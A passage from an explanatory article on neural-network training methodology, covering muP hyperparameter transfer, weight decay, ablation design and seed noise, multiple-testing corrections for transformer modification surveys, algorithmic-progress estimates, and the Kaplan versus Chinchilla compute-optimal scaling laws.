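| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 0.0625 → 0.0039 | 0.004 → 0.00025 |

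Standard practice would start the output weights at 0.0156 and use a single learning rate for all layers. With one rate, the engineer has to choose between hidden layers that change too fast and word embeddings (the input weights of a language model) that barely learn. Transformers need one more change under muP. Their attention block compares pairs of vectors of length d by multiplying them together, and muP divides the result by d instead of the usual √d because the vectors become correlated during training.

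### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If these rules capture everything that changes with width, the best settings for a small network should, once rescaled, also suit a large one. Engineers can then tune the small network and train the large one once.

Yang and colleagues tested this first on machine translation. They tuned a model with 4 million parameters, a quarter as wide as the full model with 40 million, and then copied its settings to the full model. Under the standard setup, the copied settings made the full model diverge. With muP, the median result over 25 repeated searches was 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Tuning the full model directly gave 35.00, because the same amount of computation allowed only 5 trials instead of 64. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, they tuned a smaller version with 13 million. BERT-large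 then reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version, and the search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

The largest test was on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, whose width is 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, and tuning it took 7% as much computation as the full training run. The final model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on downstream tasks as the published 13-billion-parameter model. But Yang and colleagues disclosed two flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older method of representing word positions, and the muP model had to use more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging. Some of the improvement may not have come from tuning. The translation and BERT results are better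 evidence that the rescaling matters, because in those tests copying the proxy's settings failed without it.

The theory covers width only. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings also carried over reasonably well to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, with exceptions such as the best initial weight size, which changed with depth. Settings that control overfitting did not transfer, which they expected because these depend on both model size and the amount of data. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a proxy trained on CIFAR images provided the learning rate for larger models on ImageNet. The rate worked well for wider models of the same depth but not for a much deeper one, which underfitted.

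### Whether the assumptions hold during training

The 1/n rule for Adam assumes that weight changes line up with a layer's inputs, so that their effects add up. If the changes pointed in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, the sum would grow only as √n, and the learning rate would need to fall only as 1/√n.

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this alignment in transformers on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. They trained tens of thousands of models at 14 widths from 128 to 16,384, with up to 26.8 billion parameters. In the feed-forward layers, alignment never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer under muP, it rose above 0.9 early in training and then fell to a moderate level. The assumption was therefore too strong for most of training.

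The 1/n rule held up much better than the assumption behind it. When Everett and colleagues scaled the learning rates assuming full alignment, the best multiplier on top of that scaling hardly changed with width, falling only as n^−0.06 under muP. When they assumed no alignment, the losses under muP were slightly lower, but the best multiplier fell as roughly n^−0.6. The no-alignment rule for hidden layers already includes a factor of 1/√n, so their best learning rate fell as about n^−1.1, again close to 1/n.

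Everett and colleagues found that the standard parameterization also allows learning rates to transfer across width, if each type of layer has its own learning-rate rule. This contradicts a stronger claim by Yang and colleagues, who had argued that muP should be the only parameterization that allows it. Everett and colleagues then compared losses on held-out text for the 26.8-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, using the best overall learning rate they could find in each case.

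| Initialization | Same width rule for all layers | Separate rules per layer | Separate rules and tuned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

With equal treatment, standard initialization did better in every column. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters even beat the muP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 experiment gave muP per-layer learning rates and tuned multipliers but gave the standard model neither. In the equivalent comparison here, muP wins with 2.599 against 2.625, but mainly because of the per-layer learning rates and the tuning. The smaller output weights that distinguish muP from the standard setup did not help.

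Most engineers had used one learning rate for the whole network, so per-layer rates still came from the theory. The analysis also showed in advance that widening a network causes a numerical problem, because Adam's small constant ε becomes too large relative to the gradients. Everett and colleagues predicted which parameterization this would affect most, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

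### How much of the work weight decay does

Everett and colleagues' main experiments did not use weight decay, but engineers train most language models with AdamW, which does. To apply the decay, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Dividing η by 16 therefore also weakens the decay by a factor of 16, unless the engineer multiplies λ by 16 to compensate. Several teams had found by experiment that learning rates transfer well only with this compensation, known as independent weight decay.

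Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explained why in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They looked at how much each step changes a layer's output relative to the output's current size. This depends on the relative change in the weights and on how well the weight changes line up with the inputs. With AdamW, the updates grow the weights and the decay shrinks them until the two effects eventually balance, and the relative change in the weights at each step is then proportional to √(ηλ).

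According to muP, relative weight changes should be 4 times smaller in a network 16 times wider, to offset stronger alignment. Dividing the learning rate η by 16, as muP does, while leaving the weight decay λ unchanged has exactly this effect. But when Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-type models of different widths, the wider model's extra alignment disappeared soon after training began. From then on, both widths needed the same relative change, so muP's reduction made the wider model learn too slowly. Multiplying λ by 16 restores the product ηλ and cancels the reduction.

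They attribute the loss of alignment mainly to batch size. Each example in a batch pushes the weights in its own direction. If these directions are unrelated, the other examples' combined effect on one example, relative to that example's own effect, grows as the square root of the ratio of batch size to width. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, the combined effect is about 23 times the example's own. The infinite-width theory assumes that the width far exceeds the batch size. At the start of training, the examples mostly push the weights in the same direction, so the alignment that the theory assumes holds briefly.

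On this account, muP mainly acts as a warmup, a period of smaller updates at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP's learning-rate scaling and adding an explicit warmup that began at one-sixteenth of the normal rate and rose exponentially. Learning rates again transferred well in some settings, although they had to tune the warmup, and training was less stable at high rates. A longer linear warmup did not work as well. ResNets did not need the extra warmup.

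This experiment is stronger evidence than the alignment measurements alone, because it removed the supposed cause and largely reproduced the benefit another way. It does not show how an engineer should choose λ. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the best combination of batch size, learning rate and weight decay depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula for this relationship by experiment, and a theory of width alone cannot provide one.

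### Why narrow networks are wide enough

Even a perfect theory of infinite width would not guarantee that a proxy with 256 units could stand in for a larger model. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle. For the proxy to be useful, the best learning rate must have stopped changing with width by the time the network is as wide as the proxy, but the loss must still be improving, or there would be no reason to train a larger model. Lavie and colleagues report that a width of about 500 is often enough.

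Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that give a partial answer. Under muP, a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows, and these approximately determine the best hyperparameters, while other properties that affect the loss continue to change. One of these studies, Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), notes that researchers had only conjectured that feature learning was the main cause of transfer.

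Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, derived the scaling rules without assuming infinite width or anything about alignment. They widened a network by copying its units. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. Replacing it with 16 copies, each with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v/16, leaves the network's output unchanged. For the two networks' outputs to stay equal during training, each copy's outgoing weight must change by one-sixteenth as much as v would at each step, and its incoming weight by as much as u would. With Adam, this means dividing the learning rate for the outgoing weights by 16 and keeping the rate for the incoming weights the same, as muP prescribes. Weight decay must still shrink the outgoing weights by the same fraction at each step, so their λ must be 16 times larger, which is the independent weight decay that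 engineers had found by experiment.

However, the copied network is no better than the original, because all 16 copies do the same thing. A useful wide network has units that differ, and the exact argument does not show which learning rate is best for it. Ma and colleagues add a little random noise to the copies so that they can become different, and again use the infinite-width limit to justify transferring hyperparameters between such networks.

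Rules derived from the infinite-width limit can also fail in finite networks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that muP's rules sometimes failed for optimizers that rescale whole weight matrices, because a quantity that is mostly zeros at infinite width is not mostly zeros at realistic widths. Processing the matrices in fixed-size blocks, or explicitly controlling the size of each update, largely fixed the problem.

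### How far theory guided practice

Developers of large models use this work. Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the language models trained with some version of muP. Configuration files suggest that xAI's Grok-2 used it too. The sceptical essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls muP "perhaps the clearest application" of the field's modern theory and adds that some would call it the only one.

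The theory also came before the large transfer experiments. Yang and Hu derived the parameterization by asking when an infinitely wide network learns features. Trial and error might have led to a similar rule, but it would have been harder to find. Everett and colleagues warn that when layers need different scaling, the mismatch may not show up until a model passes a certain size, when a failed run is very expensive.

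But the theory provides only the exponents. Engineers still search for the base learning rate and the multipliers on a small model, and they found by experiment that the weight decay had to change as well. The original explanation describes only the beginning of a typical language-model run, and the parameterization it singled out did worse than the standard one when both had per-layer learning rates. The rules save engineers a great deal of tuning, but someone must first choose the model's architecture, data and size by other means.

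## Ablations: changing one component and measuring

Engineers mostly run ablations to decide which activation function to use, where to put normalization and how to connect the layers, since the rules for scaling up width do not cover these choices. In an ablation, they remove or swap one component, hold the rest fixed and measure the difference, as Shazeer did when replacing ReLU with gated units.

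### The procedure

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a guide to training language models, based on the company's work on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The team ran more than 100 ablations because plausible ideas do not always work. For example, adding scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training text.

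An ablation starts from a baseline that already works. For most architecture tests, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text, which took about a day and a half on eight graphics chips. Each test changed one thing. If the change added many parameters, the team could shrink another part of the model to compensate, as Shazeer had done. The baseline and the modified model trained on the same data for the same number of steps. A change that helped became part of the baseline for the next test.

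The experimenter should choose the measure of success beforehand, because anyone who looks through a dozen test scores afterwards can usually find one that went up. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, to show how much results vary by chance.

Holding everything else fixed can be hard. Engineers often give both versions the same random seed so that they start from the same weights. But in an experiment in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), removing part of the attention block changed the order in which the program drew its random numbers, so 53 of the 140 arrays of weights that the two models shared started with different values. The experiment was meant to test whether the removed part affected the benefit of one kind of training data over another, and the estimated effect was −0.69. When the researchers copied the starting weights from one model to the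 other, the estimate became +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

### Equal tuning

A change to the network can also change which hyperparameters work best. Suppose that a baseline and a modified version reach these losses (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | Baseline | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| 0.001 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| 0.002 | 2.54 | 2.48 |

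The modification seems to raise the loss by 0.02 when both versions use the baseline's usual learning rate of 0.001, but it lowers the loss by 0.02 when each version uses its own best rate. The shared rate favours the baseline because someone chose it for the baseline. Tuning only the new version creates the opposite bias, as in the GPT-3 test of muP. A fair comparison gives both versions the same number of trials over equally wide ranges. This multiplies the number of training runs, so large surveys of modifications usually train every version with one recipe.

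*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung et al., 2021), the best-known survey of this kind, reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most did not help. The exceptions were mainly small changes such as gated units, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and changes first developed in the same codebase.

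SwiGLU was one of the successes. Narang and colleagues repeated the short runs five times, and SwiGLU had a loss of 2.127 after them, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The standard deviation of the baseline runs, their typical distance from the average, was only 0.005. The gap of 0.055 is also very close to the 0.053 that Shazeer had measured, although Shazeer was an author of both papers.

Narang and colleagues considered whether they had implemented the other changes badly. They wrote to the creators of 12 of them, and all six who replied confirmed the code was correct. To see whether tuning would help, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, and only two beat the first attempt. The better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline. But this improvement, which came partly from enlarging the model,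 was more than twice SwiGLU's advantage, so a lack of tuning could easily have hidden a benefit of that size.

They defended the shared recipe by arguing that a truly useful change should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, the settings should have happened to suit at least a few of the changes. This is a reasonable standard for an engineer who wants an improvement that works immediately. It is less fair as a test of the ideas themselves, because the recipe came from T5, a model much like the baseline, so its settings already suited the baseline.

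### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much results vary between runs that differ only in random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two effects in a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing the data order removes very little of the noise. Scores on downstream tasks can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting weights differed.

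A comparison based on one seed can therefore be badly wrong. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes two versions of an architecture, both trained with seed 42. One led at 30 successive checkpoints, but later runs showed that seed 42 was unusually good for it and unusually bad for the other, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the gap. The 30 checkpoints all came from the same two runs, so they were not independent tests. Because repeating the largest runs costs too much, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. That estimate can show how much a score fluctuates, but not whether the run's seed was lucky.

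The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and d the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)²

runs of each version. If the gain equals the standard deviation, that means 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of the modified model. If the gain is 2.5 times the standard deviation, the formula gives about 3, and in practice 4 are safer because σ is itself uncertain.

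Failing to find a difference does not show that a change has no practical effect. To show that, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checking whether a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. One comparison they reanalysed, with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were equivalent. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

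### Nineteen changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 survey with newer modifications and larger models. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using the same data and recipe and almost exactly the same amount of computation for each. Their count of 20 modifications includes the baseline, so they tested 19 changes. Their main measure was average accuracy on 12 downstream tests.

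Three runs of the baseline averaged 0.4829, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. Most modifications had a single run. The table shows some of the results. Several of these changes affect how attention uses softmax, the function that turns comparison scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

| Name | Change | Average score | Gain | Gain ÷ standard deviation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
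| Softpick | sets small attention weights to zero | 0.4922 | +0.009 | 4.47 | 0.00015 |
| HybridNorm | moves the normalization in feed-forward blocks | 0.4896 | +0.007 | 3.19 | 0.027 |
| QK-Norm | normalizes the vectors that attention compares | 0.4882 | +0.005 | 2.51 | 0.23 |
| GeGLU | uses GELU in the gated unit | 0.4834 | +0.001 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| AttnRes | mixes the outputs of earlier layers | 0.4218 | −0.061 | −29.47 | below 0.0000001 |
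| SSMax | rescales the scores before softmax | 0.4208 | −0.062 | −29.94 | below 0.0000001 |
| Sigmoid Attention | replaces softmax with a sigmoid | 0.3217 | −0.161 | −77.68 | below 0.0000001 |

The QK-Norm row shows how the correction works. Its gain of 0.005 is 2.5 times the standard deviation of 0.002. If QK-Norm had no effect and results followed a normal distribution, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur with probability 0.012, which is the p-value. For a single planned test, 0.012 would count as significant because it is below 0.05.

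But Zhao and colleagues ran 19 tests. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. For QK-Norm this gives 19 × 0.012 = 0.23, which is no longer significant. Six changes appeared to help before the correction, but only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant after it. Seven changes were within two standard deviations of the baseline. The other six scored worse, five of them significantly after correction.

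### How much three seeds can show

These p-values are calculated as if the standard deviation of 0.0021 were exact, although it comes from only three runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, here from 0.001 to 0.013. If the true value were 0.013, even Softpick's gain of 0.009 would be less than one standard deviation.

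A t-test allows for this uncertainty and for the uncertainty in the baseline's average. Comparing one run of a modified model with three baseline runs gives p-values of 0.06 for Softpick, 0.11 for HybridNorm and 0.16 for QK-Norm, so none is significant even before correction. Only AttnRes, SSMax and Sigmoid Attention remain significant after correction. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick and QK-Norm with three seeds each. Pooling these runs with the baseline's gives a better estimate of the noise, and the corrected p-values are then about 0.05 for Softpick and 0.25 for HybridNorm. The evidence that most changes bring no clear improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for either of the two apparent successes.

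Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0053 for Softpick's three runs against the baseline's three. This test still needs a correction for the number of modifications, although they argue otherwise, because they chose Softpick for extra runs as the strongest change of its kind. Multiplying the p-value by 19 to correct for them gives 0.10, which is not significant. Softpick's two additional runs scored 0.4905 and 0.4931, both above the best baseline run's 0.4853. The selection did not depend on those two runs, and a t-test that uses only them for Softpick gives a p-value of about 0.02. Softpick therefore probably does help a little in this setting, but the evidence is far weaker than a corrected p-value of 0.00015 suggests.

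Zhao and colleagues also retrained the baseline on a different make of chip. The average score changed by only 0.0001, but accuracy on individual tests changed by up to 0.029, so the near-perfect agreement between the averages was partly luck. The loss changed by 0.015, which is more than the improvement in loss over the baseline from either Softpick (0.008) or QK-Norm (0.012).

A serious failure could also raise the loss only slightly. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. SSMax's loss was 3.0% above the baseline's, and its average accuracy fell by 6 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that both methods make it harder for attention to concentrate on a single position. They write that Sigmoid Attention's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero, while its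 accuracy on each of the other 11 tests fell by 3–8 points. Those drops average at most 11 points across the 12 tests, so they do not account for the reported 16.

There may be a simpler cause. Sigmoid Attention divides its weights by the length of the input, and SSMax multiplies its scores by the logarithm of the length. The loss was measured on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same length as in training, but most test questions are shorter. If the code used each question's own length, attention would have worked differently in the tests than in training. Zhao and colleagues do not report checking this. Either way, the problem would not have been visible from the loss alone.

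### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters, with the same recipe. HybridNorm, one of the two successes at the smaller size, diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds they tried, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. They attribute the failure to a known problem: placing normalization after a block lets the signal's variance grow with depth. But they used the same learning rate as for the smaller models, whereas muP would have lowered it by a third in the hidden layers to allow for the greater width. They accept that a different recipe might have stabilized the run, so the result rules out HybridNorm only as an immediate replacement in this recipe.

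SSMax and HyperConnections, which adds parallel connections between layers, also diverged. The seven promising changes that finished training all scored above the baseline, by 0.009 to 0.017. Softpick fell from first place to sixth among the seven. A combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU came first, although its result at 1.2 billion parameters had been within the noise.

All seven comparisons at this size used the same single baseline run. If that run was unlucky, all seven changes would look better than they are, so the gains are not independent confirmations. An unlucky baseline would also help explain why all seven gains were larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion.

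### Components that depend on each other

Even with enough seeds, an ablation measures the effect of a change only in one model, with one recipe and at one size. If two components affect each other, measuring them separately can be misleading. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables of data, combined a new architecture with a new method of generating training data. The new architecture did worse than the previous model when trained on the old data, and the old architecture did no better than before when trained on the new data, so the improvement required both changes. An engineer who tried the changes one at a time would have rejected both, while one who removed them one at a time from the finished model could have credited each with the whole improvement.

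Experimenters can detect such interactions by testing combinations of components. Four components that can each be on or off have 16 combinations, and 20 have about a million. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a fractional factorial design, which tests eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the interaction of any two components cannot distort the estimated effect of a single one. However, eight combinations are too few to separate all the interactions between pairs from each other.

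Changes in loss are awkward to combine, so researchers often express improvements as savings in computation. If an old method needs computation C to reach a certain loss and a new one needs C/4, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. More generally, the gain is a function f(C) such that the new method with computation C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with C. If two improvements were independent, their gains would multiply, so gains of 2 and 3 would together give 6.

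In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablations on a small language model, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version with at least three learning rates and measured how much computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Switching from GELU to SwiGLU reduced that computation by a factor of 1.17, switching from the original positional encodings to rotary encodings (a newer way of representing word positions) by 1.44, and switching from gradient descent with momentum to AdamW by 1.67. The largest single reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from placing normalization before each block instead of after it.

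| Changes combined | Gain predicted by multiplying | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the original transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| All changes, including the move from LSTMs to transformers | 21.7 | 7.9 |

LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a network to a car. A Model T engine may hurt a modern car's performance more than its weakness alone would, because it doesn't fit the other parts. For the same reason, removing one component from a modern transformer may make that component's contribution look larger than it is.

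The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gains in the table come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Using individual training runs instead, Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 2.7 for the four transformer changes and 5.9 for all the changes. The 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55 than the table's figure is, so the evidence that the four transformer changes interact strongly is weaker than it first appears.

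### Gains that grow with scale

The same experiments left most of the estimated progress in algorithms unexplained. In 2024, Ho and others had estimated from published results that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the total was still less than 100 after adding other papers' estimates for changes the ablations had not covered.

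They looked for the missing factor among gains that change with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, choosing learning rates separately for each architecture. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. But the curves for old and modern transformers were nearly parallel, so the gain from the smaller changes hardly depended on scale.

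Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Their largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ by the usual estimate, so they extrapolated by a factor of roughly 65,000. At the larger scale, they calculate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. A better balance between model size and data adds a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes bring the total to 3,360.

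The total is very sensitive to the slopes of the curves. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that more thorough tuning might make LSTMs scale better. The growing advantage within the range they measured is therefore much better established than the factor of 352.

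The remaining gap to 22,000 may have causes other than undiscovered algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the original estimate may be about ten times too high. They also ran no ablations on training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

Small-scale ablations can also understate benefits other than lower loss. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces attention's memory use. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so the benefit seemed minor. It became important as models grew. Layer normalization, by contrast, was already useful in the much smaller networks of 2016.

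Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final size. The caution about successes fits what happened to HybridNorm. The rule about failures is riskier because some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. AttnRes may be an example. Zhao and colleagues' models scored more than 6 points lower with it at both sizes, but its developers report that it helps in a much larger model of a different type. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one measurement is enough for a gain that is the same at every scale, but a gain that depends on scale has to be measured at many scales.

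## Scaling sweeps: predicting large runs from small ones

Engineers run a scaling sweep to learn how something changes with scale. They train models at several sizes, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model that they can afford to train only once. Like an ablation, a scaling law is based on measurement, but it also gives a numerical prediction before the large run, as a theory would.

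### The formula and how to fit it

The usual formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

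To find the five constants, an engineer picks a range of model sizes, tunes the hyperparameters at each one (or rescales them by a rule such as muP), and trains each model on several amounts of text. A computer then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. A careful engineer leaves the largest models out of the fit and checks the formula against them before extrapolating further.

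*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) made this formula standard. Theoretical results for simpler cases had suggested its shape, with both exponents around one half. The paper's fit gave lower exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, with E = 1.693, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.36 and 0.48, for a loss of 2.53. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.08, and doubling the data by about 0.09.

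### Splitting a compute budget

Doubling either the number of parameters N or the number of training tokens D also doubles the compute required. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. With a fixed budget C, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens.

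The best split is the point where making the model 1% larger, and the data 1% smaller, no longer changes the loss. A 1% increase in N lowers the second term by about α% of its value, and a 1% decrease in D raises the third by about β% of its value. At the best split these are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

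The exponents a and b determine how the split changes as the budget grows. If α and β were equal, parameters and data would both grow as the square root of compute. With the constants above, a is 0.46 and b is 0.54. DeepMind had spent about 5.76 × 10²³ operations on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. For that budget, the optimum under the formula is 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

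### Two rules for the same budget

Gopher was so large partly because an earlier sweep had given a very different answer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed smooth curves over many orders of magnitude, and the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves only C^0.27 for data. Starting from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, 100 times more compute buys the following:

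| Rule | Exponent for parameters | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 billion | 69 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 8 billion | 244 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They also noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the loss predicted from compute fell below the minimum predicted for that amount of data. They therefore expected the laws to break down at or before that point. Meanwhile, developers followed the rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

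Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which model had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted the formula for loss as a function of model size and amount of training data. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

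They then predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, about a quarter of Gopher's size or less. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it predicted every part of a large text collection better than Gopher did. The compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets they had fixed in their second method.

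Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimizer, its tokenizer, its mix of training text and the precision of its stored weights. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the changes to the optimizer and the precision clearly helped on their own, so some of Chinchilla's advantage did not come from its size. In a smaller but better controlled experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one close to the 4.68 billion parameters given by the older rule and the other close to the 2.86 billion given by the new one. They used the same settings for both, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

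### Why the first sweep was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had distorted the 2020 sweep's results. The sweep had used one long schedule for all models and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This would make short training runs look worse than they are.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the procedure one part after another, measuring the exponent each time.

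| Procedure | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 sweep | 0.835 |
| Also counts the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortens the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matches the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Drops the decay, but tunes the optimizer for each size | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. With batches of about half a million tokens, small models took only a few hundred steps at their best training length. Smaller batches required a higher β₂ in Adam, as a theoretical analysis had found.

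All three problems affected small models most. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the fitted curve, so the extrapolation is wrong even at sizes where the error itself has vanished. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better rule but wrongly attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay. Decay hardly changed the exponent, and the final match with Chinchilla's rule used none. Porian and colleagues added the corrections one after another, so the size of each step in the table may depend on the order.

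Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to how parameters were counted. The 2020 sweep left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with around 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula without embeddings and used it to simulate training curves for models of the sizes in the 2020 sweep. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

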